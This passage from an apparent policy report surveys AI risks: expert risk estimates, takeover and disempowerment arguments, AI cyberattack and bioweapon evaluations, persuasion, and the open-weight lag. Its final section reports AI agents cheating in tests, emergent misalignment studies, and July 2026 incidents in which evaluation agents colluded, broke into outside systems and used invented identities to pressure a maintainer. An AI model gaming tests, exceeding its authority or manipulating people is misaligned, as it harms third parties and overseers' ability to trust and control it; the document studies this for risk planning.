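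| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, existing practices | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

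The order within the top five means little because the severity scores differ by only 0.05. The drop between the last two columns is more informative. The experts thought affordable measures would more than halve the chance of catastrophe from competition but reduce the chance from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. With such measures, their estimates for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%.

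False information includes errors that AI systems make or spread inadvertently, even the simple factual errors that should become less frequent per use. The experts still placed it among the five most severe risks, though with a lower chance of catastrophe than the other four. That fits a harm made up of many small failures, whose total grows because use rises faster than the error rate falls. The ranking does not prove this, since Saeri and colleagues asked how severe each harm would be by 2030, not how much it would grow.

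"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion or an equivalent intangible harm, so 21.5% is not the chance of a million deaths alone. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, which would allow a true figure several times lower. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey.

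Experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, which have no historical record to base estimates on, than about risks that have one, such as cybercrime. More data might eventually reduce this disagreement. The experts also disagreed about who should be responsible for some risks, which data cannot settle because the answer depends on how people think blame should be shared.

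The experts' rankings support leaving emotional dependence in the undetermined group. The closest category, overreliance and unsafe use, came 8th when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about risks outside their own field, or that the severity scale missed something. The second explanation is plausible because none of the scale's ten areas of harm, which included financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, was specifically about loneliness or mental health.

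The survey is also more than a year old. The experts answered before the attack on Hugging Face and the surge in mathematics, so a new round might produce different answers about agents and the pace of progress.

### Harms with no present counterpart

This sorting starts from harms that already exist, which is the main weakness of assuming that today's effects will grow and spread. The formula works only if planners have something to count and another year to correct mistakes. For planners, a harm differs in kind if nobody can yet count it or if it would destroy the means of recovery. There are three well-known arguments that AI will bring such harms.

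MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on how fast AI's capacity for research is growing. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year because it depends on people. They estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI contributes 1% as much research effort as people do and that its contribution grows tenfold a year. It would contribute about 10% as much as people after one year, about the same amount after two, and ten times as much after three. AI would seem to be a minor addition for most of that period before it came to dominate research.

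"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" concludes that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. To illustrate the effect on government, the paper describes the twentieth century running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Institutions would face new weapons, new claims to power and new moral questions in rapid succession, with little chance to learn from mistakes. They would intercept a much smaller share of failures because they would not have time to act.

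The argument depends on AI replacing researchers, not just assisting them, and on progress not stalling for lack of computing power or experiments. October's results in mathematics fit the prediction that progress will speed up first in fields based on reasoning, but they do not show that medicine, engineering or weapons development will follow at a similar pace.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a different danger, which requires no sudden jump in capability. They argue that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people, partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This gives people influence beyond voting and consumer choice. If AI replaces human work and judgement, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. Trouble in one system then worsens the others, as when companies use their wealth to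 change the rules. People might eventually be unable to influence outcomes at all, even if no AI system ever rebelled.

This argument is awkward for planners because each step looks like a larger version of an ordinary effect of today's AI. People could grow richer for a time while losing influence, so national income would be a poor warning sign. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related process in which small disruptions weaken a society's resilience until one event triggers a catastrophe. Planners who only added up the yearly harm from each disruption would miss this loss of resilience.

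There are good reasons to doubt such scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The economic part also requires AI to replace most human work, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved to more complex ones, whereas AI might take over the complex ones too. That reply is reasonable, but it is a forecast about what AI will become.

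Christiano makes the most urgent argument. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that even an American president could not stop them. He thinks the chance would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he hopes it is much lower because they will not.

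His reasoning starts with how AI models are trained. Developers reward models for high scores, and models increasingly cheat and deceive people to get them. More capable models would find more ambitious ways to cheat, and at some point, people who might correct or switch off a system would become obstacles to its score. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports the expert's view that an AI system could then recruit human allies and exploit quarrels between governments, companies and the public, until citizens could not tell whether AI or an abusive government was the problem.

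Christiano acknowledges that he has no quantitative model and that any figure is a subjective opinion. Infobae notes that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate of a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, whether or not it used that power.

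Mowshowitz observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. This counts somewhat in Christiano's favour, because he would have expected models to game their training before they visibly did. It also suggests that much of his confidence comes from a long-held theory, so a government that doubts the theory will reasonably give the recent evidence less weight than he does.

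### Which of these dangers are already visible

A danger is easier to plan for if a smaller, recoverable version of it already exists. Both versions must come from the same mechanism, because planners can learn little from a resemblance alone. They can then ask what would have to change for the smaller version to become the large one. The table applies this test to the main dangers in the three arguments.

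| Danger | Smaller version visible in 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Agents cheat in tests, and some took control of the computers running their evaluation | An aim of lasting control, and the ability to defeat a government |
| New weapons of mass destruction | AI systems carry out complex cyberattacks | The weapons themselves |
| Extreme concentration of power | A few companies decide who may use the most capable models | Power that courts and elections cannot reverse |
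| Gradual disempowerment | Firms leave some trading, logistics and product recommendations to algorithms | A large fall in the economy's need for people |
| Mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer | None that experts agree on | An accepted way to tell whether an AI system can suffer |
| Races to claim resources in space | None caused by AI | AI-driven industry that could use the resources |
| Dangers nobody has thought of | None | Unknown |

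AI takeover is the future harm with the clearest small-scale version today. Christiano holds that the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. It differed mainly in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he describes the harms from such incidents as very small but says that much more powerful systems might cause irreversible ones.

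The incident is good evidence that current training can produce agents that break rules together to reach a goal. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because the agents faced two companies that did not expect them rather than a government defending itself. A planner can therefore use the growth assumption for the early part of this danger, by counting incidents and recording how far each one went. The assumption fails at the point where a failure becomes irreversible, because planners cannot tell from the count where that point lies. Models that recognise tests add to this problem, since they may behave differently in an evaluation than in use.

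Gradual disempowerment has measurable early signs, but no single incident will show that it is happening. Officials could track labour's share of national income, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and how many public decisions humans still make. A sustained fall in all three would be stronger evidence than a change in one, which could have many explanations.

The growth assumption helps least with the last three rows. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about the welfare of AI systems, but the experts interpreted the question so differently that the team left the answers out of its main results. Neither a count of present harms nor a survey of experts gives officials a starting point here.

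To choose among such dangers without estimating their probability, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest asking whether preparation can wait. A government can postpone questions that future AI might help it answer. It should start early if a solution takes years to build, if the first decision will set a precedent, or if the opportunity will close. Agreements to share power, for example, are easiest to reach while nobody knows who will hold the most capable systems. If a government waits for a visible warning, the strongest party may no longer have a reason to negotiate.

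## Cyberattacks, biological weapons and persuasion

People cause some of AI's harms deliberately. A criminal can use a model to break into a hospital's computers, and a terrorist could use one to plan a biological attack. Such misuse is harder to forecast than fabricated citations because attackers change their methods when a countermeasure works. It also differs from the damage done by AI agents that exceed their instructions, which doesn't require an attacker.

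The evidence is best for cyberattacks, where governments repeat the same tests on new models and police have described real cases. The evidence on biological weapons comes almost entirely from experiments. Some experiments on persuasion are convincing, but they provide little evidence about how much AI has added to fraud or changed how people vote.

### How well AI attacks computer networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures frontier models' time horizons on hacking exercises at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

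The revision makes a large difference to policies that take a long time to take effect. Over the 18 months before Illinois's audits begin, doubling every 8 months gives about fivefold growth, while doubling every 4.7 months gives about fourteenfold. AISI does not know whether the two newer models belong to an even faster trend. Only six of its exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and the models solved nearly all of those, so AISI, like METR, needs longer tasks to measure the newest models.

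AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. It built a small simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model later succeeded in 6 of 10, so an official's record of the model's April result would have been out of date before Anthropic released another model.

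This network had deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it. AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI says it has no evidence that the acceleration will slow down.

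The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff watched the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

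Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* reports that in April the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said AI was not yet a national security threat because the new models were "not finding new attacks". But less than eight months later, AISI reported that two models had formed hypotheses, run experiments and built their own tools to get past defences, which it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. A plan that covered only more of the familiar attacks would have missed this.

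### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic described what it considered the first cyber-espionage campaign run largely by AI. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and people made a handful of decisions. The agent's output also included false reports of success, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic could see the agent's activity in detail, but outsiders can do little to check the company's account.

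A year later, ordinary criminals had access to similar automation. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool a developer had published in July, supposedly to help organisations test their defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers had used it since August in sectors including finance, healthcare, energy and government. Some gained privileged access to a network in under three hours. In South Korea, attacks on financial institutions exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.

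The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies continued to circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 installations exposed on the internet, although IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* points out that this figure does not show how many were used by criminals. The scale of an attack on customers of a cloud backup service is also uncertain. Some reports say it gave access to more than 2,250 organisations' systems, but IBTimes UK describes these as attempted sign-ins.

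ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek that rarely refused. This may be a change, since *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says most documented criminal activity had used closed models, which their developers can monitor. However, ARTEX is only one part of the criminal market, and developers are more likely to notice misuse of models they run themselves.

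In late November, an AI-assisted attack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of its online services on the fifth day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish news report. The government had not said who was responsible. Much of the harm came from the length of the outage, so planners can learn from the case without knowing how the attackers got in. A department can prepare for a long outage with tested backups and a rehearsed way to pay people by other means.

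### Encryption

Some defences, such as encryption, take far longer to replace than a backup system. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director concluded in a joint statement that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. They also confirmed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption currently in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that they did not name the systems affected. The statement does not rule out a narrow threat now or a widespread one later.

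In research published that week, Anthropic's researchers used unreleased Claude models to find a method that would let a future quantum computer solve some of the mathematical problems behind two new encryption standards faster than earlier methods allow. The method works only for keys much larger than anyone uses. In ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic says the results don't affect today's systems in practice. But they lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind of mathematics both standards rely on.

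These are among the standards the US government wants organisations to move to. Moving still seems sensible, because Anthropic considers them two of the strongest available and quantum computers are a greater threat to the older methods. But organisations should buy systems that let them replace the encryption again.

Moving to new encryption will take years. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports an American and British goal of finishing by the start of 2031. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* gives 2035 as the final date for US agencies, with earlier deadlines for the most valuable systems. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. An upgrade can't protect data they have already copied, so a ministry should start with information that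 will still be sensitive in twenty years, such as medical records or the names of informants.

### Biological weapons

For biological weapons, researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with other sources such as the internet. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial between June and August 2025. It gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

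Those percentages correspond to four and five people, respectively. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a more than twofold improvement.

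The trial is also old for this field. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Better models might help a novice diagnose why an experiment failed, or they might make little difference to someone who lacks hands-on laboratory practice. A government could reduce this uncertainty by paying for a repeat every year, with the same harmless tasks and enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

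AISI's results are more worrying. It found that, with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two findings are compatible, because someone with a workable plan may still lack the skill or materials to carry it out. But DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement by Britain's technology ministry, says AI was also helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

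Developers run their own tests against thresholds they set themselves. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A model below its developer's threshold can still be dangerous. Trials with novices also reveal least about well-resourced groups.

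The most practical defence is probably to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Suppliers check whether a requested sequence resembles a dangerous one and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could disguise some dangerous proteins from screening software. They had told the screening companies privately, so most had time to improve their software before publication. The improved software caught far more of the disguised sequences but still missed a few.

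Developers can also remove dangerous biological data before they train a model. An October 2026 study of open-weight protein models, summarised on AISI's *Blog*, found that this method is effective but that its effect may not last if somebody trains the model further. Health ministries should therefore also prepare for outbreaks they cannot prevent. Early detection, stocks of protective equipment and the capacity to make vaccines would also help in a natural epidemic.

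### Persuasion and fraud

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations are stronger evidence than agreement in a survey because donors gave up real money.

An earlier AISI study, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 models in political conversations with almost 77,000 people in the UK. The most persuasive models packed their answers with factual claims, and techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking could therefore weaken some campaigns, but only if the listener sees the correction. Journalists also can't check claims made in private conversations they have no access to.

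Participants in such experiments have agreed to a conversation. Outside a laboratory, most people delete the message or close the door, so these results do not show that AI could swing an election. Scammers don't need as high a response rate, because if AI can hold a million conversations cheaply, a scam may be profitable even when only a tiny share of people fall for it.

Official statistics show that online fraud is growing, but not how much AI contributes. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from all kinds of internet crime in 2024, up from $12.5 billion in 2023. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, said banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) since 2023. Some of that increase may have come from staff learning to look for them.

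Individual cases show that criminals use AI. RUSI reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disrupted a network in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT to run investment and romance scams and to impersonate police. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* relays an Amazon report that attackers used real-time deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. A bank that verifies customers by video alone should therefore add a check that doesn't depend on a face or a voice. For example, it could call the customer back on a number it already holds, or delay the first large payment to a new recipient.

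Governments could improve the figures cheaply by asking fraud victims whether they think AI was involved and having investigators check a random sample of the answers. Without those checks, a rise in reported AI fraud might only mean that more people had heard of deepfakes.

### The adaptation window

Many dangerous abilities appear first in a closed model and later in an open-weight one. The time in between is the adaptation window, in which defenders know roughly what is coming and can prepare.

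Open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four months on general capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short exercises and one from November 2025 on simulated attacks. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models.

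A single figure for the lag can hide large differences between abilities. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model that its Chinese developer soon released with open weights, completed the 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Mythos Preview had first completed it only about three months earlier. But in another part of the same British and American assessment, Kimi K3 produced no full exploits, while leading US models produced them in 20 of 41 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI also warns that its cyber results don't show how long the lag is in other fields, so a health ministry can't assume it has the same 4 to 7 months.

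Part of the window for the hardened network has already passed. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put comparable open-weight models between January and April 2027. Haigh expects them sometime in 2027. AISI published its result on 1 December, which left one to four months if the 4-to-7-month lag holds. Defenders who wait for public test results lose much of the window, and governments could give them more time by warning hospitals and utilities sooner.

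In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues for treating this time as an "adaptation buffer" and using it to make society harder to attack. She argues that once one company has built a model with some ability, others can reproduce that ability with less money and computing power each year. To stop every dangerous group from obtaining it, governments would have to control more and more developers and computers, and eventually monitor a great deal of ordinary computing, which she considers unrealistic and too authoritarian.

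*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) notes that nuclear controls were expensive but at least partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. A file of model parameters is much easier to copy. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that controlling development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. It urges governments to reduce the harm that a given AI capability causes at a given level of spread.

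Toner's approach is weaker where preparation takes longer than the window or where a single successful attack would be catastrophic. A country can't build vaccine factories in four months. Restricted release can give governments more time, so the two approaches partly complement each other. Governments also can't control how long the window lasts. In September 2026, according to NSA, US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American frontier models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If distillation becomes easier, the window could shrink again.

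The table lists what a government and the firms it regulates could plausibly do within 4 to 7 months, and what they would have to leave unfinished.

| Measure | Feasible within the window | Likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Repair the systems most exposed to the internet and disconnect those that don't need it | Old systems that nobody can update |
| Early access for defenders | Let security teams search their own software with the strongest models | Repairs to everything they find, and organisations without a security team |
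| Screening of DNA orders | Update screening software and check customers at domestic suppliers | Suppliers abroad that do not screen |
| Identity checks | Confirm large payments and account changes through a second channel | Victims who approve a payment themselves |
| New encryption | List the systems affected and begin with the most sensitive data | Most of the replacement work, and data already stolen |

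An example with invented numbers shows how much the length of the window matters. Suppose a health service has 1,000 vulnerable systems and repairs half of those remaining every two months. After seven months, about 88 are still vulnerable. After four months, 250 are, nearly three times as many. If the service instead repairs half every month, about 63 are left after four months. Faster repair can more than make up for a shorter window, but systems too old for updates remain vulnerable at either pace. Haigh advises taking those offline.

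### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The same model can help a criminal find a security weakness to exploit or an engineer find and repair it. *The AI Security Landscape*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, therefore calls such abilities dual-use. Which side gains more depends on who has the model first and what each side must do after finding the weakness.

Defenders have advantages in computer security. They know their own networks, can search their software for flaws before releasing it, and can often use the best closed models months before criminals have an equivalent. An attack on the hardened network cost $168 in computing, which would also be a low price for a company testing its own defences. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July. ARTEX also produces a lot of suspicious traffic, which gives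 an alert security team a chance to notice it.

An attacker needs only one way in, whereas a defender has to find the weakness, write a repair, check that it breaks nothing, and install it everywhere. AI speeds up finding weaknesses more than it speeds up the other steps. The FBI says ARTEX is especially effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals, and three hours is little time to organise a response. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) cautions that outside help may also be scarce in a wave of attacks, when many victims call the same few specialist firms. In Britain, GCHQ is building an AI-powered national defence system, but ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* notes that it may take five years. At their current lag, open-weight models would match today's frontier in a small fraction of that time.

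Attackers will therefore probably gain more than defenders over the next year or two, at least against organisations that are slow to fix software weaknesses. Defenders could gain more in the longer term if software companies use AI to remove most weaknesses before release. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that AI will strengthen defences only if governments and firms deploy it deliberately. Public money would do most good where fixes are slowest, such as in small hospitals, local councils and the suppliers that connect to larger networks. Large banks can mostly pay for their own protection.

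The balance between attack and defense is different in biology. Attackers still have to do physical work, which slows the harm, but so do defenders, who can't protect people as quickly as they can patch software. AI might speed up vaccine design without speeding up trials or manufacturing. Attackers would therefore have a lead of months if an attack succeeded, so it is worth spending heavily on prevention even if a successful attack is unlikely.

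There is too little evidence to say who gains from AI persuasion. A chatbot that can talk people into bad investments could presumably also talk people out of them, and a bank could offer a chatbot that does this to customers before they send a large payment. The bank could run an ordinary trial to find out whether customers would listen to it.

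## AI agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent can also do damage without being asked to. One common cause is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game from about a decade ago, in which an AI player learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. A similar search for shortcuts led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

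### Cheating in tests

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but could not get a reliable figure because the model cheated so often. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

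Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt that involves cheating as a failure. Scored that way, GPT-5.6 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Other ways of counting gave very different results.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
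| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or 18 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. An official who compares models by time horizon should therefore check that METR treated cheating the same way for each. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating is also unreliable, because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

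The lowest figure matters most to a customer who wants working software, because cheating produces nothing useful. For a security official, skill at cheating is itself a capability. METR also believes the wording of a task affects how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate from one test may not hold in another.

### Whether a bad habit spreads

Cheating confined to coding tests would mainly be a nuisance to testers, but the greater concern is that a narrow bad habit could change how a model behaves elsewhere. Betley and colleagues found an effect of this kind in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they took models that already had safety training and trained them further on code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions.

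The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a coding model from the Chinese Qwen family. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. This suggests that the models learned from the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

Other narrow subjects can have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models trained on bad examples from medicine, finance and sports respectively. Each model answered 168 questions outside its training subject, eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

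Lower rates are harder to interpret. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested models trained on harmless preferences, using another AI model to judge their answers. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. An earlier study had found 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. Any narrow training may disturb a model a little, so a rate of a few per cent is poor evidence that malice has spread. The rates near 30% are harder to explain this way, although the experiments used different models and questions.

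In these experiments, researchers chose the examples that the model copied. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic cause, the rewards a model gets during training. They told a model about certain cheats, either in its instructions or through documents added to its training, and then rewarded it for passing programming tests in which the cheats worked. The test environments came from Anthropic's real training process. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

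Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic's models and training environments are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt at AISI to reproduce it with four open-weight models. All four learned to cheat when their instructions described the cheats, even with a request not to use them. When the models knew about the cheats only from about 70,000 made-up documents, two of the four learned to cheat.

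Golechha and colleagues then averaged each model's rate of misbehaviour over six tests. For the models that had learned to cheat from documents, the average ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of the misbehaviour came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. The model with the 12.8% average framed the colleague 65% of the time but rarely misbehaved in the other tests. In two models, the documents alone had raised the average, before the models were rewarded for cheating. The Anthropic team had not found this in its own model.

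Cheating seems easy to teach, but its effect on a model's other behavior varies a lot between models and even between training runs of the same model. Planners should expect a model that cheats in one programming task to cheat in similar ones, but they have much less reason to assume it will behave maliciously in everything else.

### Three discoveries in July 2026

Within ten days in July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that AI agents in their own hacking tests had attacked outsiders.

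OpenAI's case was by far the largest. On 8 July it started a round of ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit software flaws, with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data.

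The agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI believes they attacked mainly to look up solutions, while METR concluded that they were mostly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. The attack could not have improved their results. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

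Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Some agents refused to join in. One agent paused after noting that it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, eight days after the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The company later paused some of its training.

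METR's account is the best outside evidence, though its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to three organisations' real systems. The earliest was from April. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

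Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion, so there may be other cases that nobody has discovered.

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access to find out what they could do. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure someone who maintained a public software project into accepting malicious code. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world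 harm.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, included an unauthorised action. Most of these actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, and the one-in-five figure is not a general rate of misbehaviour for the model.

### Whether misalignment grows with capability

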